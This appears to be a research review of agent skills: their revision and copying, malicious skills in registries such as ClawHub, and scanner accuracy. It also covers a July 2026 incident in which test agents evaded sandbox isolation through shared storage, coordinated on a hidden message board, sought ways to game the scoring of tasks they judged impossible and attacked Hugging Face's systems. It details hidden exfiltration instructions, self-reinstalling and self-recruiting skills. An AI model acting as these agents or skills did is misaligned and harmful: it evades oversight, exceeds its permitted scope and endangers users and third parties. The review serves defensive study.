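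Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, found 296,051 candidate skill files in active GitHub repositories with more than three stars. About a third had no substantive revision. For their main analysis, they kept 84,200 skills with more than three commits (saved sets of changes) between September 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 58.5% had fewer than five revisions and 4% had more than 20. Revisions came in bursts, and 83.1% were made within a week of the previous one. Because the sample excludes skills that rarely change, it overstates how much maintenance a typical public skill gets.

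A language model classified the changes in 5,628 of the most actively revised skills. About half (50.4%) improved a skill that already worked, for example by adding missing steps or making the description easier to match to a task. In another classification of the same changes, 13.1% simplified the skill or removed unneeded material. Only 4.7% affected the steps for checking results.

Huang and colleagues also examined 876 commits intended to improve security. One scanner found fewer serious risks after only 15.2% of these commits and more after 12.5%. A second scanner found fewer after only 10.8% and more after 7.3%. The scanners may have missed some improvements, but a commit labelled as a security fix is weak evidence that a skill has become safer.

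Huang and colleagues don't distinguish changes by people from changes by agents. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reports the signature of an AI agent or bot on 37.6% of commits that revised skills and on 40.5% of other commits in the same repositories. Agents therefore seem to be about as involved in revising skills as in other work on these projects. The true share could be higher, because some tools don't sign their commits. A signature also doesn't show whether the agent decided to change the skill or a person told it to.

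### When a repair doesn't reach the copies

When an original skill is updated, most copies do not receive the update. Gao and colleagues followed 2,462 copies of software-engineering skills. About 75% were almost identical to the original when they entered the new repository, and 53% never changed afterwards. Of the copies that never changed, 40.2% missed at least one update to the original. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the original had changed, and 62.3% of these copies lacked the original's update. These figures imply that just over a fifth of the copies with an updated original received the update. Seddik found almost the same rate in the much larger network, where 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. The rate is much higher for copied files of program code, 47% to 84% of which received security fixes in research that Seddik cites.

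A flaw in a skill can keep spreading after its author corrects the original. Suppose a skill for clearing temporary files contains a command that can also delete a user's documents, and that the skill has 972 copies, as many as web-design-guidelines. When the author corrects the original, 203 copies receive the correction at Seddik's rate and 769 keep the flaw. Another 200 projects then copy the skill, each choosing at random among the original and its 972 copies. About 158 of them get the flawed version, which brings the number of flawed copies to 927.

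In practice, the outcome would depend on a few large collections. If all 200 projects copied from the same collection, either all or none would get the flaw. Seddik's rate also covers all kinds of edits, and more people might update if they heard about a dangerous command.

The author in this example has no list of the copies. A search for the exact text would miss edited copies. A clone detector would find many of them, along with some unrelated skills, but someone would still have to check each file for the faulty command.

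A record of origin in each copy would make outdated copies much easier to find. It would list the address of the source, the version copied and a fingerprint of the text. Anyone could search for the address to find the public copies, and the version would show which of them predated the repair. If each copy kept the full chain of sources, the search would also find copies of copies. An agent could check the record before using the skill and warn its operator if the copy was outdated. The record wouldn't repair the copies, and people who had edited theirs would still have to merge the correction. People could also delete the record, and an attacker could forge it unless publishers signed it.

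Seddik recommends that projects store a reference to a numbered version instead of a copy. A project could then adopt a repair by changing the number. If it always fetched the newest version, repairs would arrive sooner, but so would malicious updates.

### What keeps skills from working elsewhere

A skill file that is copied exactly may still fail when it is reused elsewhere. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files from 20,556 repositories for 31 possible defects. They found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files, but many of the defects are minor. For example, 44.3% of the files repeat the skill's name as a heading.

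In 52.3% of files, the description doesn't explain when to use the skill. This defect is more serious because an agent may never open the file. In a keyword-search test, the right skill ranked first 88.5% of the time when its description was free of this defect and similar ones, and 82.6% otherwise. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap may be smaller for real agents, which choose skills with a language model.

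Checks for fixed patterns found ties to a particular model, folder layout or operating system in only about 6% of files, but they can miss other local assumptions. Gao and colleagues describe an Android skill whose adopters had to swap one programming library for another to suit their project. According to Seddik, many skills stored for use with other agents refer to tools that exist only in Claude Code.

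At least 14.4% of the files in the study by Zhang and colleagues carry explicit marks of AI authorship. These files averaged 3.23 defects, compared with 2.34 for the rest. They were also more likely to have safety defects (18.9% against 8.2%) and portability defects (12.8% against 4.6%). This doesn't show that agents write worse skills than people, because many AI-written files have no mark and careless authors may be more likely to leave a mark in.

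One repository supplied 17,284 of the files, or 12.5% of the sample, so it could noticeably affect any average. The AI-marked group has only 19,857 files, so if most files from this repository carry the mark, the comparison mainly reflects a single source.

### Instruction files and working routines

Projects also give agents standing instructions in files that apply to every task. The most common are AGENTS.md, an open format, and CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. *Agent READMEs* (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files for three coding tools from 1,925 repositories that showed signs of agent use. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) surveyed 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026, whether or not they used agents. It found AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or both in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular.

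Projects are converging on one format. Between January and August 2025, 73.7% of new adopters started with CLAUDE.md, but since May 2026 only 17.1% have. Some tools can also read instructions written for others without rewriting. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenHands reads both AGENTS.md and the rule files of Cursor, a rival tool. Hermes Agent accepts these and CLAUDE.md, but blocks any file that appears to contain an attempt to hijack the agent.

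The wording of instruction files spreads much less than the practice of having one. Zarzycki found that only 3.4% of projects with such files shared a paragraph with projects from at least two other owners, and about half of these also contained text from a generator or tool. Text from common software is more prevalent than text copied between projects. In 15.8% of cases, the text matched the output of a coding agent's own command for creating an instruction file. The web framework Next.js inserted the same kind of warning about its programming interfaces in 44 projects.

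About half of the projects (49.7%) include an instruction for agents to verify their work before declaring it finished. Since the projects share so little text, most probably didn't copy this instruction word for word. People or agents may have passed on the idea in their own words, or many projects may have arrived at it independently.

Routines are easier to trace when they belong to a named collection of skills, such as obra/superpowers, which contains routines for planning, writing and testing software. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,264 forks (linked copies of a whole repository) of superpowers and five other collections. It identified 1,126 adapted versions, 694 of them from superpowers, so very few people who forked a collection publicly changed its existing skills. Among the adapted versions, 40.8% changed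 the steps of a procedure, 25.3% changed the rules for choosing what to do, and 23.9% changed general rules of behaviour. These changes often occurred together, for example when a new step required a new rule about when to take it.

Wu and colleagues also found that 18.6% of the adapted versions added security-sensitive text, most often references to files that may hold passwords or other secrets. But Seddik compared adaptations with the exact version each project had copied and found that most of the added security-sensitive lines replaced similar ones. The 18.6% figure therefore probably overstates how often adaptation introduces a new risk.

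## Reported cases of malicious skills spreading through registries

A registry lets someone who publishes a malicious skill reach many agents at once. Since January 2026, security companies and academic researchers have reported thousands of malicious skills. Most of these reports show that someone listed a harmful skill, and some also give a download count. They contain much less evidence that agents ran the skills outside a test, and no evidence that an agent passed a malicious skill to another agent.

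### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first large campaign hit ClawHub at the end of January. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill, which posed as a trading bot, to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu.

The security company Koi (2026) described the attack the next day and named it ClawHavoc. Its researcher Oren Yomtov checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, working with an OpenClaw agent that regularly installed skills from the site. They found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign because the tactics were nearly identical.

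Attackers disguised the skills as tools that OpenClaw users were likely to want. Koi counted 111 disguised as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as tools for working with YouTube videos, 34 as tools for trading on the prediction market Polymarket, and 28 as tools for keeping the user's software up to date. Another 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's own installation program, often with a spelling mistake, to catch people who mistyped it.

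The documentation looked professional, but the helper program it listed as a prerequisite was malware. On Windows, the malware could record keystrokes. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The attack therefore worked only if the operator, or an agent following the skill file's instructions, installed the second program. Antiy puts more emphasis on the operators, who are used to adding components to get AI tools working. Koi points out that an agent also has little reason to question a prerequisite. Neither company counted how many people or agents installed the program.

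The other six malicious skills used different methods. Two contained a working search tool that also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another was disguised as a weather service and sent the agent's stored access keys to an outside website.

Neither report describes an agent recommending any of these skills to another agent. The campaign grew because a few accounts kept uploading.

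### Why the counts range from 341 to 1,184

Koi found 341 malicious skills among those listed on ClawHub around 1 February, or 11.9% of the total. By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, but their share had fallen to less than 8% because harmless skills were being added faster.

Antiy had already counted 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February. It searched ClawHub's historical repository, so its total includes packages that the site had since removed. After the clean-up, ClawHub had 3,498 skills, and Antiy reported that 60 of the malicious packages were still accessible. Most of the 1,184 were no longer among the 3,498, so dividing the first number by the second, which gives 34%, does not measure the share of skills that were malicious.

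New uploads also explain some of the difference. The account hightower6eu had 677 malicious packages by 5 February, almost twice as many as it uploaded on 31 January. A second account had 390. Together, the two accounts supplied 90% of Antiy's total.

A larger count doesn't necessarily mean more kinds of attack. Most of the 335 skills in Koi's list share a base name with several others and add a different random ending. Without these endings, the list contains fewer than 30 names. Counting distinct designs instead of listings would make the campaign look much smaller, even though the risk to anyone searching ClawHub was the same.

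### Confirming 157 skills out of 98,380

*Do Not Mention This to the User* reports a far lower rate in a much larger collection. The researchers gathered 98,380 skills in January 2026 from SkillsMP and a similar index, skills.rest. They did not use ClawHub, so their data don't cover the ClawHavoc uploads there.

The researchers called a skill malicious only if it showed signs of intentional abuse, such as stealing passwords, secretly running outside code or overriding an agent's safety rules. They first searched the files for suspicious patterns and had a language model read the instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed all of these and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

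Most of the other 605 were harmless security-related tools, such as password managers. Stopping after the first step would have given a figure of 4.4% instead of 0.16%.

The true number is probably higher than 157, because a harmful skill may do nothing in its first minute. The researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. About 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. Another 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired, and the researchers didn't establish how many of these were harmful. The total would be about 235 (0.24%) if none were harmful and about 4,100 (4%) if all were. The upper figure is unlikely, because programs often wait for a particular input for innocent reasons.

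The confirmed malicious skills show that an attacker can do a lot of harm with ordinary language. One email skill told the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address without asking or telling the user. Another was an almost exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that made the agent upload the user's files. Of the 632 harmful elements the researchers labelled, 84% were in SKILL.md files rather than in scripts.

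A single publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills in the larger study. Each imitated a different brand, but all used the same template. Koi's rate of 11.9% is about 75 times as high as the larger study's 0.16%, mostly because one campaign uploaded a burst of skills to what was then a small registry. Without that campaign, Koi's sample has six malicious skills out of 2,522 (0.24%). Without its largest publisher, the larger study's sample has 72 out of 98,295 (0.07%). With both removed, Koi's rate is only about three times as high.

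The studies also measured different stages. All 157 skills behaved maliciously when run, but the researchers observed this only in their own test environment. The registries have since removed them all. The study doesn't show how many agents had installed them before that.

### Rates from 0.16% to 18.5%

The results of other early audits of OpenClaw skills also differ. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, classed 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious. An audit's timing could greatly affect its result. Antiy's timeline names only four malicious skills released before 31 January, so a crawl one day before the mass upload would have found almost no malicious skills.

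The number of cases also depends on how "malicious" is defined. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, examined 3,984 skills from the main marketplaces for the security company Snyk. They confirmed 76 malicious payloads (1.9%), but 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical security problem, which may be an honest mistake. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET checked about 900,000 skills and classed around 25,000 as suspicious but only a little over 3,000 as malicious. In both studies, the broader category was seven or eight times as large as the narrower one.

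The largest recent total comes from VirusTotal, a service where people submit files for checking. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) counts 6,637 malicious skills among 35,878 submissions, or 18.5%. People may be more likely to submit skills they already suspect, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of malicious skills in a registry. In 62% of the malicious skills, the harmful part was a plain-language instruction, with no malicious code. In 90 of them, the author had also hidden the instruction from people viewing the file.

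| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | How the skills were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Everything listed on ClawHub around 1 February |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | Publicly available OpenClaw skills |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Skills from major marketplaces |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Two indexes of GitHub in January |
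| ESET, in Expert Insights | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3% | Skills analysed in the first half of 2026 |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% | Skills submitted for checking |

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, after the company discarded many false alarms. JFrog published this count in May, five months before VirusTotal's figure, though some later coverage treats it as current. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing detection programs, includes 703 malicious ClawHub skills that researchers confirmed by hand, all from only 50 accounts. These totals can't be added because the same skill may appear in several of them.

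Most of these figures come from security companies, many of which sell protection against malicious skills. Koi's post ends by promoting the company's own checking tool. But commercial interest doesn't explain the whole range of figures. *MalSkills* (2026), an academic study, examined 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious (0.27%), which is close to ESET's 0.3%. The highest rates come from ClawHub during the campaign and from files that people chose to submit.

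### What download and install counts add

Download counts could show which of these skills reached many agents, but they are easy to misread.

The 60 malicious packages that Antiy found still online had 14,285 downloads, an average of about 238 each. This was high for packages that were probably no more than ten days old. In mid-March, Hu and colleagues found that most ClawHub skills had only 30 to 60 downloads. The malicious packages may have attracted many victims, but security researchers and automatic copying programs would also have downloaded them. Attackers may also have inflated the counts themselves, which a flaw that Silverfort later described would have allowed them to do.

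Zenity (2026) reported much larger numbers at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. The company ran skills from public registries in a contained environment with fake passwords and files, and found dozens that were malicious. More than 30% of the skills it considered dangerous used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run outside malware.

Zenity reported that one malicious skill had more than 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months. The skill reached the top 150 of a popular registry, which could have brought it more installs. Zenity didn't explain in its announcement how the registry counted installs or how many agents ran the skill. Vercel has found faked installs on skills.sh, so a high rank doesn't prove real use.

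Zenity also found a family of cloned skills with 1.7 million downloads. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers first copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords and other credentials. They could start from working products because projects share their skills openly.

The 1.7 million downloads don't necessarily mean 1.7 million victims. The figure covers a whole family, so an agent that downloaded three of its members, or the same one three times, could count three times. Some downloads may also have come before the attackers added the harmful code. If three-quarters did, only 425,000 downloads fetched a malicious version directly. Agents that already had the harmless version would receive the code only if they updated. The total presumably comes from the registries' counters, which can't show whether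 those agents updated.

In both of Zenity's cases, the skills were downloaded or installed many times, if the counters are roughly right. Zenity observed the harmful behaviour in its own test environment, which shows what the skills could do but not how often they did it on users' computers.

One of the skills Zenity tested told the agent to change its system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it. An operator who deleted the visible folder could later find the skill installed again. This makes the skill harder to remove, but it doesn't spread the skill to new agents. Another skill replaced Claude's built-in skill for creating skills without telling the user.

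### A harmless skill said to have reached 26,000 agents

The security company AIR published a fake skill to test how far it could spread. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR listed the skill in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe, although its behaviour could change after the check. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts.

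The skill was designed to be harmless and collected only the user's email address. AIR could have counted the agents that ran it by counting the addresses they sent. If the 26,000 figure was obtained this way, it is the best evidence in any of these cases that agents followed a skill after downloading it. The figure may instead come from the marketplace's counter, in which case the doubts about other install counts also apply to it. Constantin attributes the number to AIR, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

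As with any advertised skill, the total can't show whether agents also passed it on to one another. The demonstration shows that a paid advertisement can be enough to spread a skill, so an attacker may not need agents to recommend it.

### Skills that asked agents to recruit others

A few skills have come closer to self-propagation, because their own text contained instructions for agents to spread them. The clearest example is "wake-up", which VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described on 5 February. Its SKILL.md contained an invitation to join a "collective consciousness" and instructions to recruit other agents. New members could name the agent that had referred them when they registered, and the site behind the skill recorded these "infections".

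Like Moltbook's skill file, the skill used the agent's heartbeat to bring the agent back to the site every four hours, where it could receive new instructions and upload text.

VirusTotal calls this a "semantic worm" and compares it to a multi-level marketing scheme. But it also says the skill looks like an art project or a social experiment, and it reports no case of an agent recruiting another. The evidence shows that someone listed the skill and wrote instructions for spreading it, but not how many agents downloaded it, ran it or passed it on.

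The site's referral records could help answer the last question. If 1,000 agents had registered and 50 of them named another agent as their referrer, each agent would have brought in 0.05 others on average so far. The records alone wouldn't show whether an agent or its operator made each recommendation. VirusTotal's post doesn't include any figures from them.

The same post discusses "devinism", a self-described "benign memetic virus" and first AI religion. Its installer added reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, where they could remain after the operator deleted the skill. VirusTotal again reports no spread to a second agent.

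In April 2026, ClawSwarm reportedly consisted of 30 skills with about 9,800 downloads in total. The skills registered agents with an outside network and contained a request to recruit other agents. Downloads by researchers and copying programs could account for most of the total, which averages about 327 per skill.

VirusTotal's October post describes 14 skills that contained usable documentation followed by a hidden line that registered the agent with the ClawSwarm hub. One skill looked up information on the Hedera blockchain, so an agent could do the job its operator wanted while also joining the network. The hidden line also included an address for contacting the hub again. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) treats enrolment with an outside control server as a separate type of attack because the server's owner could later send the agents orders.

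However, enrolment doesn't show that one agent recruited another, because each agent could have joined after its operator found the skill in a registry. VirusTotal doesn't say how many agents enrolled, and it reports no recruitment by any of them. A low level of recruitment would also be hard to notice in the download counts. If all 9,800 downloads had come from real agents and one in a hundred had recruited another, there would have been only 98 recruits.

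In laboratory tests, agents passed on instructions of this kind, most effectively when a skill carried them. But in those tests an attacker was talking to the agents, and another agent was available to receive the instructions. An agent that installs "wake-up" or a ClawSwarm skill to do a job may have no other agent to contact.

*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that reportedly looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents for a cryptomining operation. A badly protected system can be taken over without the agent there choosing or recommending a skill, so the case shows that a malicious agent can seek out others, but not that a malicious skill has spread from one agent to another.

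## The July 2026 case of OpenAI agents sharing methods on a message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated began communicating with one another while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program through a specified flaw. Each worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, but the sandboxes all fetched software from the same storage service, and some agents discovered they could leave messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

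The agents had no registry or common skill format, but they passed on much of what skills contain, such as procedures, scripts and rules for working together. Nobody planted the first message, unlike in the experiments with self-propagating instructions, where researchers did.

### How the investigators worked

Most of the evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. This often let them see what an agent had read before it acted, which nobody studying Moltbook could do.

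The data cover most of the activity on the board. METR took 100 messages at random and found the agent that had probably written each one for 99 of them. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts had covered only about 30% of the activity, and METR revised its account substantially after OpenAI supplied more. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for use of the board or signs of the intrusion, so METR couldn't compare these agents with similar ones that never found the board.

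The analysis is less reliable than the data. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes, and one invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had given a misleading picture of them.

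OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says it has marked every omission that matters to its conclusions. Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the team took no payment and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. OpenAI did provide free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

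### The first hours

By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some agents were already exchanging messages in one part of the storage service. Several hours later, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, which didn't know about this earlier board, started the main board in another part by asking for help with a task it had judged impossible. Agents used the new board far more, but METR doesn't explain why. A small lead may have been enough, since a board with more messages is easier to notice and more useful to join.

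Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The number of agents doubled about every half hour during the first three hours, but at the average growth rate of the next three, doubling would have taken almost six hours. Growth may have slowed because most of the running agents that were likely to look in that part of the service had already found the board. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, after OpenAI launched new batches, so a growth rate for the whole period would partly reflect OpenAI's launch schedule.

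OpenAI says the first message-board entry after it rebuilt the service appeared at 16:01 on 8 July, about seven hours before METR says the main board started. The two times may mark different events, because PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could create folders in the service about seven hours before it used a folder's name to ask for help.

Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but agents soon posted mostly information and ideas. METR's program sorted about 63,000 messages from the whole period into questions, information and results. About 59% were information or ideas, and 30% were questions or requests. The 59% figure includes thanks, greetings and acknowledgements, so it overstates how often agents shared a finding.

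### Notes, tasks and tools

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. It asked for PHASEONE10841's notes and received them as a file, split across several messages. The new agent's reasoning shows that it skipped a check because the notes recorded that someone had already done it. This is much stronger evidence of adoption than a reply promising to save some advice.

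The successor, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], then began to organise the others. It sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July as other coordinators took over. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that METR could trace to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

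Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked on joint projects, mostly looking for a general way to pass tasks they considered impossible. METR believes the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One agent, PHASEONE[big], had others recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left to lose.

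The agents shared more than 5,000 files, and how a method was packaged seems to have affected whether other agents adopted it. At least three agents had apparently worked out one prohibited technique before a fourth made it popular. The fourth published ready-to-use code with instructions, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had used the technique. One of the first three stopped running seconds after succeeding, and METR found no sign that the other two had published a similar package. METR isn't sure that packaging explains the difference, and some of its reconstructed times may be wrong.

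False beliefs spread the same way. The agents' virtual computers sometimes reset without warning, and many agents tried to work out why. An early theory was that the computers were running out of memory, but other agents reported resets when they had plenty free. Later, one agent saw two waves of resets and used the interval between them to predict a third. It persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the wave didn't come when predicted. Corrections could spread as easily as mistakes when agents could check a claim against their own experience, but they couldn't check a prediction before acting on it.

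### Rules for working together

The agents also developed signals for dividing up work. An agent could claim a job as its "owner", post HOLD to ask others to wait, or object with STOP or VETO. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up a similar case and learned from how another agent had handled it, although nobody had written that precedent down as a rule. It then announced a countdown and put the file back when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

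Compliance was uneven. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that obeyed a HOLD during the attack, and another that ignored requests to pause. It also describes an agent that doubted whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted GO, a signal meant for avoiding collisions, with a six-minute deadline, the agent treated it as permission despite its doubts.

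METR traced one convention, the personal mailbox, closely enough to distinguish invention from copying. An agent created the first mailbox on the evening of 9 July because the board's main list had become too long, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent with the same problem created another, apparently without having seen the first. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that. Within seven minutes, another agent had inspected it, decided to use "this new convention" and made its own, which is the first clear case of copying that METR found. By the end of 13 July, the board had 19,504 messages that used mailboxes.

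At least the first two of the four mailboxes were parallel discoveries by similar agents facing the same problem. Without access to the agents' reasoning, it would look as if the idea had passed from one agent to the next through all four. Parallel discovery also complicates estimates from adoption curves.

Another practice, signing messages with cryptographic keys, spread faster. Early on 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Agents then began to sign their messages so that readers could check that messages under one name came from the same writer. The first key appeared at 07:33 and the nineteenth at 09:50. Two keys appeared about a second apart, so those agents were probably reacting to the same earlier message and not to each other.

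The 19 agents signed 429 messages that day, but one agent wrote 90 of them and three signed only one each. At least one agent had adopted the habit of trusting signatures without the check that makes them trustworthy, and acted on a signed message it hadn't verified. A count of signed messages doesn't show whether agents check signatures.

### Why hundreds joined the attack

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that were exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the method and posted its own version. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

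*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) offers another explanation for what looks like rapid contagion. Graber used METR's data on 684 attackers to build a mathematical model in which agents respond to the overall situation, not to particular agents. Each agent joins when the expected benefit of attacking outweighs the perceived risk. Because agents differ in what they believe, each discovery announced on the board can bring in another group, even if no attacker influences any other. If so, the board worked more like a registry's front page than a chain of recommendations, and removing a post early could have stopped most of the adoptions it caused.

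Graber divides the agents into about a dozen that made the important discoveries, about a hundred that reproduced and packaged them, and roughly 700 that responded. The model describes only the last group and can't explain when the discoveries happened. Graber also refined the model several times to fit this one incident, so the fit doesn't prove the explanation is right.

Agents influenced each other to some extent. METR had its analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labelled 97 as wanting information about how the test would be scored, 25 as acting on a direct assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't check the labels in detail. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

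Comparing agents that arrived at the same time with the same remaining budget could help settle the question. If those that had received an assignment from a coordinator joined earlier or more often, personal contact mattered. Graber points out that the published data don't record which agents received assignments, or when.

Agents that joined the attack rarely gave it up. Graber counts only 28 of 684 that did so while still running. Activity fell sharply on 12 July because a large share of the agents, including several of the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time, at about 01:30. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down, so the fall is not evidence that they had given up the attack.

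OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but doesn't report how many refused. METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Its classification may count even brief participants as attackers, so the figure of over 90% doesn't show how committed the agents were.

### What the agents had in common

About 95% of the agents involved ran the same experimental OpenAI model, and almost all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had similar problems. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that none of its models had solved, which made up only 22% of the test. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. These conditions could have led many agents to search the storage service independently, and METR suggests they also helped agents understand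 each other's very short messages.

Some agents may have been inclined to build a message board before they saw one. Agents had used earlier boards since May, but OpenAI replaced the storage service on 6 July and erased those messages. Testing resumed the next day, and within about a day agents were exchanging messages again, although they couldn't have got the idea by reading the old posts.

OpenAI says the behaviour arose during the experimental model's training. Some agents left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves, and other agents found the notes and learned that they could communicate. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the behaviour, which the company thinks began as an extension of the teamwork it trains its models to do with an official tool. If OpenAI is right, a habit can pass from one generation of agents to the next through training, without any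 file or message that researchers could trace.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) show more generally how similar circumstances can lead separate agents to the same harmful act. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. Agents running five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs.

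The evidence for transmission is strongest where an agent used something specific that another had made, such as the successor's notes or the copied mailbox. OpenAI's report adds a case of transmission between models. On 19 July, a week after the most important coordinators of the attack had gone, agents running a different experimental model found technical material that the earlier agents had left in the storage service and used it to regain administrator access.

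## Tests of the measures meant to stop harmful skills

OpenAI put its agents in separate sandboxes but left them a shared storage service, which the agents turned into a message board. Measures against harmful skills can have similar gaps. A registry can scan a skill before listing it, an operator can check it at installation, the host software can limit what it does while running, and the registry can remove it later. *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a 2026 survey, argues that the weak point can lie at any of these stages. Researchers have tested scanners much more thoroughly than the other measures.

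### Three scanners compared with human judgement

Xiong and Zhang examined three scanners whose verdicts ClawHub published in June 2026. One uses a language model, another looks for fixed patterns (static analysis), and the third, VirusTotal, combines results from many antivirus engines. All three had given a verdict on 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702 (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446.

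Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right, so Xiong and Zhang compared the verdicts with human judgement. They needed the exact files behind each verdict, but their archive of ClawHub's files ended on 20 March, so they kept only skills whose latest version matched the archived one file by file. This left a pool of 276 skills, 122 with at least one flag and 154 with none.

They drew 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills from this pool. They grouped the flagged skills by which scanners had flagged them and the unflagged ones by how much privileged access their text suggested, then sampled from every group to include rare combinations. Each sampled skill is weighted by the number of skills it represents, so if 20 of a group's 30 skills are sampled, each counts as 1.5.

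Two reviewers independently judged all 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 skills raised a concern that warranted human review.

| Scanner | Share of skills warranting review that it flagged | Share of other skills that it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
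| Static analysis | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |

Among the skills that no scanner flagged, 24.16% warranted review. By these figures, treating a flag from any scanner as a warning would catch about 65% of the skills that warranted review and wrongly flag about 31% of the rest. Adding the other two scanners to the language model would produce few more correct warnings and many more false ones.

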